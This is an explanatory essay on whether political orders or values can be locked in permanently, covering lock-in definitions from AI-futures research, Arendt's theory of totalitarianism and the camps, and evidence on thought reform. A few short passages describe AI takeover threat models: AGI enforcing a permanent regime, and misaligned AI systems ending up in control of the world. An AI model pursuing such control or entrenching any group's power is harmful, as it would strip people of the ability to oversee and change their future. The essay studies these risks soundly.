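# Can a political order or its values be made permanent?

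## What would it mean for a political order or its values to be locked in?

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in means an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of that future by making most of the alternatives very improbable. The feature could be who rules, how they rule, or what the people with power believe and want. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, points out that many past emperors and dictators would probably have kept their societies unchanged forever if they could. Since about 2000, a fairly small group of philosophers and AI researchers has asked whether new technology could give some future ruler or majority the means to do so.

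Nazi Germany is the standard example of a regime that sought permanence and failed to achieve it. In September 1934, at the Nuremberg party congress, Hitler had a deputy read out a proclamation that the revolution was over and that Germany would not have another for a thousand years. According to *Evolution Not Revolution* (1934), a wire report in New Zealand's Evening Post, he added that the Nazi leaders would not surrender their power to anybody, that the army's position as sole bearer of arms gave the state its final security, and that the four million Germans who had voted "No" made him smile. He also said that a new European war would inevitably produce Communist chaos. Hitler started a European war five years later, and the "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in defeat after twelve years in power.

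To last the thousand years Hitler promised, the Reich would have needed more than to win the war or avoid it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, lists four things that have made states unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Foreign armies ended the Reich before death or rebellion could. The regime had dealt with its organised rivals at home very early. According to *Germany*, a Time magazine article, the Enabling Act of March 1933 undermined the opposition parties within weeks. But Hitler was already 45 when he promised the thousand years. Some forty generations would have had to follow him, with each set of successors wanting roughly what he wanted and each generation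 of soldiers willing to obey.

It is also unclear what would have had to survive for the Reich to count as locked in, because a ruler (or ruling group), a system of government and a set of values can each outlast the other two. If the Reich had won the war, Hitler might still be in charge in 2934, kept alive by a cure for ageing. Or he might be long dead while the one-party state continued under people he would have despised. Or the party might have dissolved while everyone with influence still took its racial doctrine for granted. The philosopher William MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that some of the American founders' liberal values have persisted for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. If a set of values includes a method for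 revising itself, he counts that method as one of the values. A constitution that fixes only that people will decide things by vote would lock in very little about values.

### Three definitions

The term came out of work on catastrophes that humanity could not undo. Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By this definition, a tyranny would have to be permanent to qualify. On Bostrom's account, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover.

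Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He described a "world in chains" to the Los Angeles Review of Books, in which a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and humanity may never escape. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change".

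Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject defining lock-in as the impossibility of change, because one must first say which beings count and what options each of them has. This is difficult when some beings have been built to dislike certain changes. If an AI guard has the key to a gate but is designed never to want to use it, it is unclear whether opening the gate is possible. They avoid this question by defining lock-in through probability. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards.

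They give special attention to global value lock-in. Before such an event, powerful actors might come to adopt many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much narrower set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it. Because the definition covers only powerful actors, a world in which billions of people hate the official creed can still meet it, provided those people have no way of gaining power.

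MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but he finds "lock-in" an awkward word for it because the definition sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good or bad we should expect even the very distant future to be.

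Most of the time the three definitions pick out the same worlds, and a secure global tyranny satisfies them all. They come apart over less obvious cases:

- Suppose the rulers of the world could alter the social order tomorrow, and will never choose to. MacAskill uses this case against any definition built on the impossibility of escape. Read literally, Ord's wording leaves such a society open, because somebody in it has the power to change it. By the probability test it is as closed as a society can be. MacAskill regards such worlds as some of the central ones that the word "lock-in" should capture, and it is hard to disagree: a subject of those rulers would gain nothing from hearing that change was possible in principle.
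- Suppose either the United States or China comes to dominate the world, and its form of government then changes dramatically over the following centuries. No particular regime has become permanent. MacAskill would still count the event, because which country won could affect how well things go over the very long run.
- Suppose that moral reflection would sooner or later lead every civilisation to the same values, whatever its early history. Those values might then be almost impossible to change, and so fit Ord's wording. No event would have locked them in on the other two accounts, since the outcome was never really in doubt and no turn of history could have altered it.

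Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the probability definition puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that, after long reflection, is unlikely to change its mind but remains willing to. Ord's version distinguishes these cases better. But the probability definition is more useful for asking whether an order could be permanent, because it covers every way in which change might fail to happen.

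### Unable or unwilling

An order can be unchallengeable because everyone who challenges it loses or, as in the case of the rulers who never choose to change anything, because nobody with any power wants to challenge it.

Ord's types of dystopia, as the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry on the subject explains them, fall on either side of this line. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the order and imposes it on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, although it contains almost nothing of value. Ord's remaining type is the undesired dystopia. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it endures because whoever defies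 it first dies. Challengers lose here, as they do in an enforced dystopia, but to their fellow citizens rather than to a tyrant.

The two kinds of permanence have different weak points. An order that rests on force has to win every serious contest it faces, and one defeat can end it, as defeat in 1945 ended the Nazi regime. An order that rests on people's unwillingness to challenge it lasts until somebody powerful changes their mind or somebody who thinks differently comes to power. The two kinds therefore need different evidence. The history of armies, police forces and coups helps show whether a regime can defeat its challengers. Whether it can stop people from wanting to challenge it depends on upbringing, propaganda and belief, and a regime that is very good at surveillance may still be hopeless at persuasion.

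Real orders combine inability and unwillingness to change. In most of the scenarios in this literature, the mass of people are unable to change things and a small group at the top is unwilling. Hitler's proclamation combined them in the same way, with an army to deal with the four million and leaders who would never give way. More ambitious rulers try to make the population unwilling too. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought totalitarian regimes aimed at this when they tried to destroy people's capacity to act unpredictably, and MacAskill imagines future rulers who don't need to watch their subjects because they have designed them to approve.

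### How long is permanent?

The recent literature on lock-in considers much longer periods than the thousand years Hitler wanted for his Reich. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that would pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call global value lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation itself ends, though they also apply the term to shorter lock-in if it holds for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is. By that standard, a Reich that lasted a thousand years would not have counted as permanent lock-in, unless it had left permanent effects.

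These spans require very different levels of stability. If an order has the same chance *h* of ending in every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, *h* must be about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,400. Even a regime that stable would have effectively no chance of lasting a million years, since the odds are the same as those of a fair coin landing heads a thousand times in a row. Even odds at a million years require a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. To get the risk that low, the usual causes of political change would have to more or less stop operating, and being somewhat better at repression than past governments would not be enough.

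But the risk need not start that low. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years and use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then forty, until they reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in may then have no single date, and the point of no return may come long before anyone can hold power indefinitely.

All of these are claims about probability. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable, they mean that it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, with the weather and the genes of unborn people still left to chance. A person today can be unsure what probability that observer would give, and so can reasonably think an institution 50 per cent likely to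 be very stable. Their argument is also mostly about whether such an institution would last if people with enough power set out to build it, rather than whether anyone will. A reader can accept this argument and still think a permanent order improbable.

### Four terms from the AI literature

In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. This standard is demanding but does not require superintelligence, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their argument does not require it either. AGI matters here because rulers have always had to work through other people, such as soldiers, clerks and heirs, who have desires of their own. If machines could do all the work that keeps an institution running, the institution would no longer depend on what those people want.

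That helps only if the machines do as intended. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or owners intend, and nobody has fully solved it yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that people would solve it with enough time and effort. They add that if people kept building ever more capable systems without solving it, AI systems with goals nobody chose would probably end up controlling the world, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary politics.

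Value drift is gradual change in the goals of a person, institution or AI system that its founders did not intend. Keeping an exact copy of the founding text does not prevent it. The text of the Bible survives, but it does not settle what its authors would have thought about moral problems raised by new technologies, so each generation of readers has to work that out for itself. An AI system could have a related problem because it must keep learning to be useful. If its values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them.

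A dominant institution is a state, coalition or other body with uncontested military and economic power. The idea is close to Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A dominant institution would have no reason to fear foreign armies like those that ended the Reich. MacAskill argues that lasting effects do not strictly require a dominant institution, since a country might lock in its own order and keep a stable share of world power, or two countries might bind each other by a treaty that AI systems enforce.

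### Lock-in is not bad by definition

Unlike Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, lock-in is not bad by definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that AGI might preserve, for example, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction or a rule that future decisions be made democratically, and that people might want to enshrine some basic human rights for a very long time. They think some stability may even be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later. The arrangement they find most plausibly good is an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

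Each generation would be choosing which values to approve for lock-in. MacAskill worries that moral progress may work the way the physicist Max Planck thought science does, with older people dying and people with fresh views replacing them. If so, a generation that locked in its best convictions would also lock in its mistakes. MacAskill also observes that a liberal democrat might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist takeover in some later century, and a fascist would have the same reason to rule out liberal democracy.

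## What did Arendt mean by totalitarianism, and did she think it could last?

Arendt was a German Jew with direct experience of Nazi Germany, one of her two main examples of totalitarianism. According to The New York Review of Books, the Gestapo arrested her in 1933, and after her release she fled to Paris and remained stateless for eighteen years. She escaped from an internment camp at Gurs in France and reached New York in May 1941. When reports of the death camps came in early 1943, she and her husband did not believe them for six months, because the killing had no military use. Her theory grew out of that puzzle. Hitler gave the extermination camps the use of transport routes his armies badly needed, and Stalin's police arrested people who had opposed nobody. She thought the old idea of tyranny could explain neither.

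Arendt developed and revised her theory in three main texts. *The Concentration Camps* (1948), an essay in the magazine Partisan Review, drew on books by the camp survivors Eugen Kogon and David Rousset. *The Origins of Totalitarianism* followed in 1951. *Ideology and Terror* (1953) began as a journal article and became the closing chapter of the book's later editions. According to *The Three Phases of Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism* (2002), an article in the journal Social Research, this last text changed her account of what drives the system. In the first edition, rulers use terror to make a story about conspiracies look true, while in the later editions they use it to push history along a course set by their ideology. The later editions contain both explanations because Arendt never removed the first. Robin (2013), in *The History of Fear, Part 4*, adds that she completely overhauled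 her theory of terror in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, though *Origins* was, at least until recently, the more influential book.

### Why she did not call it tyranny

Western political thought had long called lawless rule by one man tyranny. A tyrant uses power arbitrarily and for himself, and he and the people fear each other. In *Ideology and Terror*, Arendt conceded that Hitler and Stalin ignored law in the ordinary sense. The Nazis never bothered to revoke the Weimar constitution, and Stalin's government defied its own constitution of 1936. But Hitler claimed to carry out the law of Nature and Stalin the law of History, rather than their own wishes, and both were prepared to sacrifice everybody's immediate interests to these laws.

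A law in a constitutional state stays fixed while people act within its limits. The laws that Hitler and Stalin appealed to describe a movement in which supposedly inferior races and dying classes disappear, and the ruler speeds up their disappearance. Arendt argued that such a law can have no end point. If Nature's law is that the unfit must be eliminated, it would stop operating once no unfit people remained, so the rulers have to keep finding new people to call unfit. She expected the killing to continue even if they came to rule all of humanity.

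A tyrant uses terror to frighten or remove opponents, and can ease off once they are dead or silent. Arendt thought totalitarian rulers did the opposite, and wrote in the 1948 essay that the camps expand as opposition shrinks. The police then go after what the later editions of *Origins* call "objective enemies", people whom the ideology has marked for removal whatever they have done. Fear stops being useful as a guide to staying safe, because good behaviour no longer protects anyone, as it can under a tyrant. Loyalty does not help either. On Arendt's account, foreign communists who went to Moscow learned that the regime regarded them as a menace. Himmler picked his SS candidates from photographs, by racial criteria alone.

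This describes Stalin's terror better than Hitler's. *The Three Phases* points out that Nazis and acquiescent Germans outside the targeted groups were largely safe from Hitler's police, while Stalin's purges fell hardest on loyal Bolsheviks and, for a time, on the secret police. Arendt herself noted the difference at a Harvard conference in 1953. In the book she repeatedly suggests that defeat in the war stopped the Nazi regime before it had fully developed. That may be true, but it is a guess about something that never happened, and much of her general theory depends on it.

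Arendt used "ideology" to mean a way of thinking that starts from a single premise, such as that all history is a struggle between classes, deduces everything else from it, and lets no experience count against the result. She thought Hitler and Stalin added nothing to the ideas they inherited except complete seriousness about them. In her account, they reasoned that if there are dying classes, their members should die, and that anyone who accepted the first claim but shrank from the second was stupid or a coward.

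Her best example is the Soviet purge victim who confesses to a crime he did not commit. She reconstructs the case that the Party puts to him roughly as follows:

1. You agree that history is a struggle of classes and that the Party leads it, so on historical questions the Party is always right.
2. By the law of history, certain crimes are due at this moment, and the Party must punish them. For that it needs criminals.
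3. Either you committed these crimes or the Party has called on you to play the criminal. In both cases you have objectively become its enemy.
4. If you refuse to confess, you stop helping History and become a real enemy, and you contradict everything you have lived for.

The reasoning is absurd, but a man who has given his life to the first step will struggle to say which later step he rejects. Arendt thought this inner pressure worked on thought as terror worked on action. It also helps explain her odd remark that a convinced Nazi or Communist is not the ideal subject of totalitarian rule. A person who forms his own convictions might revise them, so the rulers want people who can no longer tell fact from fiction or form convictions at all. Such people don't rebel because they have become incapable of deciding to, unlike the citizens of Ord's desired dystopia, who like their world.

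Arendt thought loneliness makes people susceptible to this. She distinguished it from isolation, in which a person cannot act politically because nobody will act with him, and from solitude, which is harmless because he still has his own company. Every tyranny isolates its subjects, but it leaves them their work, their private lives and their thoughts. A lonely person feels that he belongs nowhere, often most sharply in a crowd, and eventually loses even the conversation with himself. He clings to logic because it is all he has left, since two and two make four for anybody. Arendt believed that industrialisation, imperialism and the collapse of old institutions had turned loneliness from a marginal experience into an everyday one. Her evidence in the essay is thin: a remark by Luther, an anecdote about Hegel's deathbed and two poems by Nietzsche. This is probably the hardest part of her theory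 for a historian to test.

### How the camps worked on a prisoner

Arendt held that the rulers had fully tested this kind of domination only in the concentration camps. She described three steps by which they turned a prisoner into what she called a living corpse.

The first step was to kill the "juridical person", meaning a person's standing in law. A convict still has that standing, because the law attaches a particular penalty to what he did. Arendt noted that the authorities kept the camps outside the penal system to prevent any such link between act and penalty. Ordinary criminals were usually sent there only after serving their prison sentences, when they were legally entitled to go free. She thought the juridical person was harder to destroy in a guilty man than in an innocent one. Europe's stateless refugees had found that stealing something improved their position, because it gave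 them the rights the law grants a thief. For Arendt, the most suitable inmates for this purpose were therefore people who could connect their arrest to nothing they had done.

The arrests also had to be arbitrary. Kogon, whom Arendt quotes, thought the camps would have died out if the Gestapo had arrested only opponents. And if the police had followed any rule, however vicious, people would have learned to obey it. The rule would have become a new system of justice, and anyone who obeyed it would have been a legal person again. So the rulers had to take away the whole population's rights, and even free consent was an obstacle to them.

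The second step was to kill the moral person by making it impossible to do good. Arendt begins with martyrdom. A protest needs witnesses to mean anything, and Rousset wrote that the camps left none. Relatives outside came under pressure to forget. Arendt repeats a story that when Polish women insisted on knowing where their husbands were, the Soviet police told them that a Soviet wife in their position gets a divorce and looks for another man. Inside the camps, the SS made prisoners responsible for much of the administration, so that they had to choose between sending their friends to die and helping to murder strangers. Arendt also repeats Albert Camus's account of a woman in Greece whom the Nazis let choose which of her three children they would kill. Somebody in that position cannot follow their conscience, because every option is murder.

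Individuality, the fact of being this person and no other, was the last thing left to destroy. The attack on it began in the cattle cars, where guards packed hundreds of naked people together for days. It continued with shaved heads, camp clothing and torture controlled so that it did not kill quickly. In the first camps most of the torturers came from the SA, the Nazi party's street fighters. Arendt thought they often acted from hatred and resentment, which she saw as a last remnant of humanly understandable feeling. The SS men who took over from them worked coldly and systematically. The camps became what Kogon called "drill grounds", where perfectly normal men learned to be full members of the SS.

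Arendt argued that the concentration camps destroyed spontaneity, which she defined as "man's power to begin something new out of his own resources", something that can't be explained as a reaction to surroundings and events. A prisoner without it only reacts, like Pavlov's dog, which she called the model citizen of a totalitarian state. As evidence, she pointed out that condemned prisoners very seldom tried to kill an executioner before they died, there were scarcely any serious revolts, and even at liberation prisoners carried out very few spontaneous massacres of SS men.

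### Why "laboratories"?

Arendt thought that obedience was not enough for a ruler who wants unlimited power, because people who support him of their own accord can also withdraw their support. He must therefore treat freely given friendship as no less dangerous than open hostility, and he is safe only when people no longer initiate anything themselves. For this reason, Arendt thought the camps, which looked useless, were more essential to the regime's power than any other institution. The regime trained its elite troops there, and a vague fear of the camps kept everyone else apathetic. The rulers also used them as laboratories, trying out on prisoners what they hoped eventually to do to the whole population.

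The experiment tested whether human nature can change. Arendt believed the camps had disproved the idea of a single human nature fixed for all time, though the political philosopher Eric Voegelin objected. Sensible observers had relied on that idea when they predicted that such regimes would calm down after some early excesses and everyday life would reassert itself, and Arendt called their reasoning a tragic fallacy. But without the camps, she wrote, rulers and ruled alike would quickly have sunk back into their old routine, as the observers expected.

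### Did the camps achieve total domination?

Arendt contradicted herself on how successfully totalitarian rule destroys individuality. In the 1948 essay she writes on one page that this destruction is "almost always successful", and on another that the rulers pursue their aim "never with complete success". Elsewhere she calls individuality the hardest part of a person to destroy and the easiest to repair. She also says a prisoner who rises from the dead like Lazarus "finds his personality or character unchanged".

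*Hannah Arendt and the idea of total domination* (2010), an essay in the journal Holocaust and Genocide Studies, addresses this inconsistency. It argues that moral life survived in the Nazi camps, where prisoners helped one another, and that "total domination" therefore does not accurately describe life there. Kogon, a survivor, had similarly reported that most prisoners left with the convictions they had brought, if anything more strongly held. Arendt knew this, because she quotes him in a footnote, where she also mocks Rousset for ending a long book of horrors triumphantly. An essay in Partisan Review (1983) goes further and denies that the last part of *Origins* describes what happened in the camps at all. It says that anyone who compares that part with a reliable history will see the difference.

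Her picture also leaves out a great deal of the killing. As *The Three Phases* explains, the core of her account first appeared in a 1947 review of a book about Soviet camps. When she writes about Nazi camps, she mainly means the older concentration camps in Germany, where the SS often postponed death. Her description hardly fits the killing centres in occupied Poland, because the SS was not experimenting on the characters of people it murdered within hours of their arrival.

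Arendt could reply to the evidence of mutual aid that her main claim is about what the rulers were trying to do, which a prisoner sharing his bread does not refute. Most of the testimony also comes from people who survived to give it, and prisoners who had sunk into the state she describes presumably died sooner and left fewer memoirs. Total domination may have been real for some prisoners, some of the time, without being the condition of a whole camp. But the first reply conflicts with her use of the camps to prove that human nature is changeable, because they cannot prove this if the rulers only aimed at total domination.

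The critics seem right that nobody achieved total domination over any large group of people. Arendt's own remark about Lazarus may be an even bigger problem for a ruler who wants permanence. If a prisoner's character comes back once the terror stops, the camp has suppressed it without replacing it, and the rulers must keep up the terror for as long as they want the effect. That requires guards who can organise things and deal with surprises, and a population of Pavlov's dogs could not supply them.

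### The frozen lake and the torrent

Most people who use the word "totalitarianism" mean something different from what Arendt meant. The best-known account of the usual meaning is Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski's *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), which lists six features of a totalitarian system: an official ideology covering all of life, a single mass party (usually under one man), a terroristic police, a monopoly of mass communication, a monopoly of weapons, and central control of the economy. A regime could have all six features and do much the same thing every year for a century.

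In a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Hannah Arendt* (2000), edited by Dana Villa, the political theorist Margaret Canovan compared Arendt's model of totalitarianism with the dominant one. The dominant model suggests a frozen lake, which is rigid, uniform, transparent and still, while Arendt's suggests a mountain torrent that sweeps away everything in its path. Both include coercion and an all-embracing ideology, and both apply to regimes of the left and the right, so readers easily confuse them. But Arendt's regime has hardly any structure. *The Three Phases* describes a leader who duplicates offices and keeps shifting the real chain of command so that no group can gain a secure position. Even a finished utopia would hinder him, because it would limit what he could do next.

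Historians have found that the image of the torrent fits Nazi Germany in particular. Canovan quotes Hans Mommsen, who wrote that Nazi politics released enormous destructive energy "while proving incapable of creating lasting political structures". The sociologist Michael Mann counts both Nazism and Stalinism among the rare "regimes of continuous revolution". The clearest examples of the frozen lake, according to Canovan, have come from communist countries. Arendt applied the term "totalitarianism" only to Hitler's and Stalin's regimes, which leaves out Fascist Italy and the Soviet Union before and after Stalin.

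Whether people think totalitarianism could be permanent depends largely on how they picture it. By "stable totalitarianism", most writers on lock-in mean something like a frozen society, a workable system that is alarming partly because it might last. If totalitarianism is instead a movement that has to keep going, permanence seems less likely.

### Why it would have to rule the world

Both versions of Arendt's theory imply that a totalitarian regime cannot rest while other countries exist, but for different reasons.

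In the first edition, the problem is that the followers live inside a fiction. The Nazis organised theirs around a Jewish world conspiracy, and Stalin around a changing cast of Trotskyists, saboteurs and foreign spies. *The Three Phases* explains Arendt's argument that the mere existence of ordinary life elsewhere contradicts the fiction, so the rulers expand to make the world consistent with it. Victory at home also undermines the fiction because it leaves no conspirators, so the secret police must produce some. Arendt compared the ruler to a man who keeps insulting another man until everybody knows they are enemies, so that he can kill him and plausibly claim self-defence.

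In the later version, the ideology concerns mankind as a whole, so control of one country is only a stage. Arendt thought terror could not be fully effective until it had pressed every human being on earth into a single moving mass, and that until then rulers would still need ideology to guide people's behaviour. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism* also interprets her as saying that perfect totalitarian rule presupposes that one movement has conquered the world.

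Arendt offers an argument here, not just a hope or a fear, and it helps explain why totalitarian regimes stayed aggressive after aggression had stopped serving profit or security. But Stalin ruled for about 25 years beside a hostile capitalist world, so an outside world evidently need not bring such a regime down quickly.

If the movement did conquer everyone, it would be a dominant institution, which many writers on lock-in would expect to be much more secure. Arendt thought it would still have to keep killing, because its law requires new victims forever, but she never quite shows that it would then collapse. In a 1946 article, which *The Three Phases* quotes, she did say that the machinery of imperialism ends by devouring itself, and she counted Nazism as the extreme case of imperialism. She dropped that theory about a year later. *Ideology and Terror* sketches a "perfect totalitarian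 government" in which all men have become One Man and terror alone keeps everything in motion, and nothing in the sketch makes it break down. She had other reasons for thinking totalitarianism would not last.

### Did she think it could last?

Arendt denied that totalitarianism could last whenever she addressed the question directly. Canovan reports that even in the first edition of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, with Stalin still alive, Arendt suggested that her own generation might see the end of totalitarianism, which would leave little behind except exhausted peoples and economic and social chaos. In *Ideology and Terror* she likened it to a sandstorm that could cover the inhabited earth, but she did not think it could "establish a permanent world", because totalitarian domination, like tyranny, "bears the germs of its own destruction".

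Arendt's metaphor rests on an argument. Montesquieu had held that tyranny is the only form of government that decays from within, while the others fall to outside causes. Arendt adds that this is because power comes from people acting together, and a tyrant who rules by fear stops them from doing so, which leaves everyone powerless. Totalitarian rulers go further, because the loneliness they organise destroys all human living-together, presumably including the cooperation that their own regime needs. The argument is reasonable but short, and it gives no timescale. Tyrannies with the same internal weakness have sometimes lasted for generations. Arendt herself did not put much weight on it, and said that such considerations were of little use as predictions and even less as consolation. She worried that totalitarianism might ravage the world before anything new had time to establish itself.

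Her other reason is natality, her name for the fact that every birth brings someone new who can start something new. The essay ends on this idea, with Augustine's line that man was created so that there might be a beginning. This is partly an argument that rulers can never finish breaking people, because they have to start again with every newborn child.

But natality cannot show that the rulers will fail. A person able to begin something may never do so, or the police may stop him first, and Arendt's own account of the camps describes people losing this ability long after birth. She also assumes that rulers cannot influence what kind of people come into the world, which some writers on advanced AI no longer assume. She is stating a hope when she says that every end in history contains a new beginning and calls this beginning a promise.

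The Nazi regime fell to foreign armies, which tells us little about whether it would have decayed by itself. Stalin's death in March 1953 was a better test of Arendt's view. *The Three Phases* says that when she wrote the book, she saw no reason to think his system would end with him, and that she avoided the word "Stalinism" because it made the evil sound like one man's abuse of power. Canovan says that Arendt later admitted the Soviet Union had been totalitarian only during his rule. *Assaulting Arendt*, in First Things, attributes the 1966 revised edition to the uncertain status of postwar Stalinism.

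Arendt based this later judgement on what had happened, not on hope or deduction. It supports her view that totalitarianism in her sense does not last, and in this case it ended without an invasion. Her 1948 essay had said that without the camps, rulers and ruled would settle into a routine, and they did so after Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners.

But the routine was a one-party dictatorship that survived until 1991. Friedrich and Brzezinski's list still fitted that dictatorship fairly well, even though the constant movement had stopped and the regime had become much more static. By Arendt's definition, a regime that stops moving is no longer totalitarian, so some of her confidence that totalitarianism cannot be permanent comes from how she defined it. That part of her argument gives no reason to expect a calmer and better organised oppression to end.

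Arendt feared the recurrence of totalitarianism more than a single regime that never ended. She thought that, once invented, this form of government would probably remain a possibility, as monarchy and tyranny have despite many defeats. One reason she gave in 1948 was that populations were growing almost everywhere, economic and political upheavals kept making masses of people superfluous, and the Nazis had demonstrated the quickest way to get rid of them. She expected the idea to occur to millions whenever there seemed to be no decent way to relieve misery. Those who took it up would not need to believe in race or class struggle.

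This is a forecast, and the record since then is mixed. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, no later regime has met all of Arendt's criteria. Mao's China came closest but was not really committed to world domination. The essay also describes how some two million people died under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, which purged even those who professed the greatest loyalty, and how 800,000 Tutsi were murdered in Rwanda in a hundred days. Canovan nevertheless judges that the half-century after *Origins* was less grim than Arendt had expected, especially in Europe. Canovan credits much of this to the long postwar economic boom, and warns that a global recession much deeper than that of the 1930s could bring similar disasters back.

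## Have regimes succeeded in remaking the people they ruled?

The best-known objection to Arendt's claim that human nature can change came within two years from Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who had fled the Nazis in Vienna in 1938. He thought the claim made no sense. Baehr and Wells recount in *Debating totalitarianism* (2012) that the founding editor of The Review of Politics commissioned Voegelin in 1952 to review *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, gave Arendt the right to reply and let Voegelin add a concluding note. Much of the exchange, published in 1953, concerns how to study totalitarianism, but part of it addresses whether a regime could ever produce people who would not want to be rid of it.

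### Voegelin and Arendt on changing human nature

Voegelin agreed with Arendt that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself". But he objected to her next sentence, writing in *Hannah Arendt and the Constants of Human Nature* that he could hardly believe his eyes. Arendt had written that the experiments in the camps seemed to destroy people without changing them, but that conclusive results would require control of the whole world.

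Voegelin argues that a "change of nature" is a contradiction in terms. In his view, a thing's nature is what makes it the kind of thing it is, so if somebody takes that away, the thing no longer exists as that kind of thing and does not acquire a new nature. An experiment on the whole of mankind, he concludes, could not change human nature any more than an experiment on one prisoner could. VoegelinView's *The Methods of Voegelin, Strauss, and Arendt*, an essay that sides with Voegelin, gives the example that people can destroy a cat but cannot turn it into a dog.

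Voegelin then accused Arendt of sharing an assumption with the regimes she opposed. He argued that by treating the question as open, she had conceded that human beings might remake themselves without reference to anything beyond this world. He called this outlook "immanentism" and thought that liberals and totalitarians shared it.

Arendt replied that the relation between essence and existence was more complicated than Voegelin allowed. He had written in one of his own books that one might almost say man had no soul before the Greeks discovered the psyche. If so, she answered, people had reason to fear that man might lose his soul after the discoveries of totalitarian rule. Her main point was a practical one, that totalitarianism, if it succeeded, would wipe out freedom more thoroughly than anything people had ever witnessed. Anyone who still insisted on an unchangeable human nature would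 then have to conclude either that man himself was being destroyed or that freedom had never been essential to him. She wrote that "no realm of eternal essences will ever console us" if man loses his essential capabilities.

That either/or looks like a fair application of Voegelin's own definition, though VoegelinView calls it an obvious non sequitur. If freedom is part of human nature, people who have permanently lost it are no longer human in his sense, and if they are still human, freedom was not part of their nature. The VoegelinView essay also objects that some camp survivors did not lose their souls, which counts against Arendt's evidence but not her reasoning.

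Voegelin and Arendt would judge a regime's success differently. Voegelin would count nothing as success. If a government turned all its subjects into docile creatures who never disobeyed, he would say that it had destroyed human beings and replaced them with something else. No evidence could refute this view, but it offers little reassurance, because the docile creatures might keep the regime going indefinitely. For Arendt, a regime succeeds when people no longer begin anything new, whatever philosophers call the result. VoegelinView's *Eric Voegelin and Hannah Arendt on the Nature of Totalitarian Regimes* connects this with *The Human Condition* (1958), where she argued that acting among other people, with unpredictable results, is what makes a life human. She had not yet developed that theory when she answered Voegelin, though she touched on it in a longer letter to him that she drafted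 in 1951 but never sent.

Arendt's test is the more useful one for judging whether an order could be permanent, but most rulers don't need to meet it. A ruler does not have to abolish his subjects' capacity to act if they have come to share his beliefs, or if they never want to use that capacity against him. Voegelin also made a testable claim, that situations "require, but they do not determine, a response". If he was right, the same indoctrination should work much better on some people than on others.

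### Converting adults

Chinese "thought reform" is probably the closest real counterpart to the experiment Arendt described, since the officials who ran it wanted to convert their prisoners as well as break them. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied its effects by interviewing forty people in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s. Twenty-five were Westerners, most of them recently out of Chinese prisons, and fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland. He described the effects in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961).

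In the prisons, the process started with an attack on the prisoner's idea of who he was. Cellmates whose own reform was further along shouted accusations at him for days. Guards kept him chained and awake until he began inventing crimes to confess. Then the officials became kinder, so that he learned to associate confession with relief. In the months or years of group study that followed, a missionary or doctor learned to describe his life's work as a service to imperialism and to criticise himself before anyone else could.

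Thought reform could be very effective while it lasted. Some prisoners came partly to believe in crimes they had made up. Most of the Westerners Lifton studied came out confused and frightened, and a few defended their captors. But when he followed up a few years later, most had rejected the doctrine, some more firmly than before their arrest, although many still struggled with guilt and the memory of having given in. The evidence from the Korean War is cruder. China and North Korea held several thousand American prisoners and put many of them through political instruction. At the end of the war, 21 refused to go home, but most of them later returned to the West.

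Lifton's evidence has a serious gap because he interviewed only people who had left China. The Westerners went back to families, churches and newspapers that all told them the doctrine was false, and the Chinese subjects had chosen to leave. His sample excluded converts who stayed in places like Shanghai, where everybody around them repeated the doctrine. His interviews therefore show only that the effect of intense pressure on an adult tends to wear off once he returns to people who reject the doctrine. Under a regime that ruled everywhere, he would have no such people to return to, as Arendt suggested when she wrote that the experiment needed global control.

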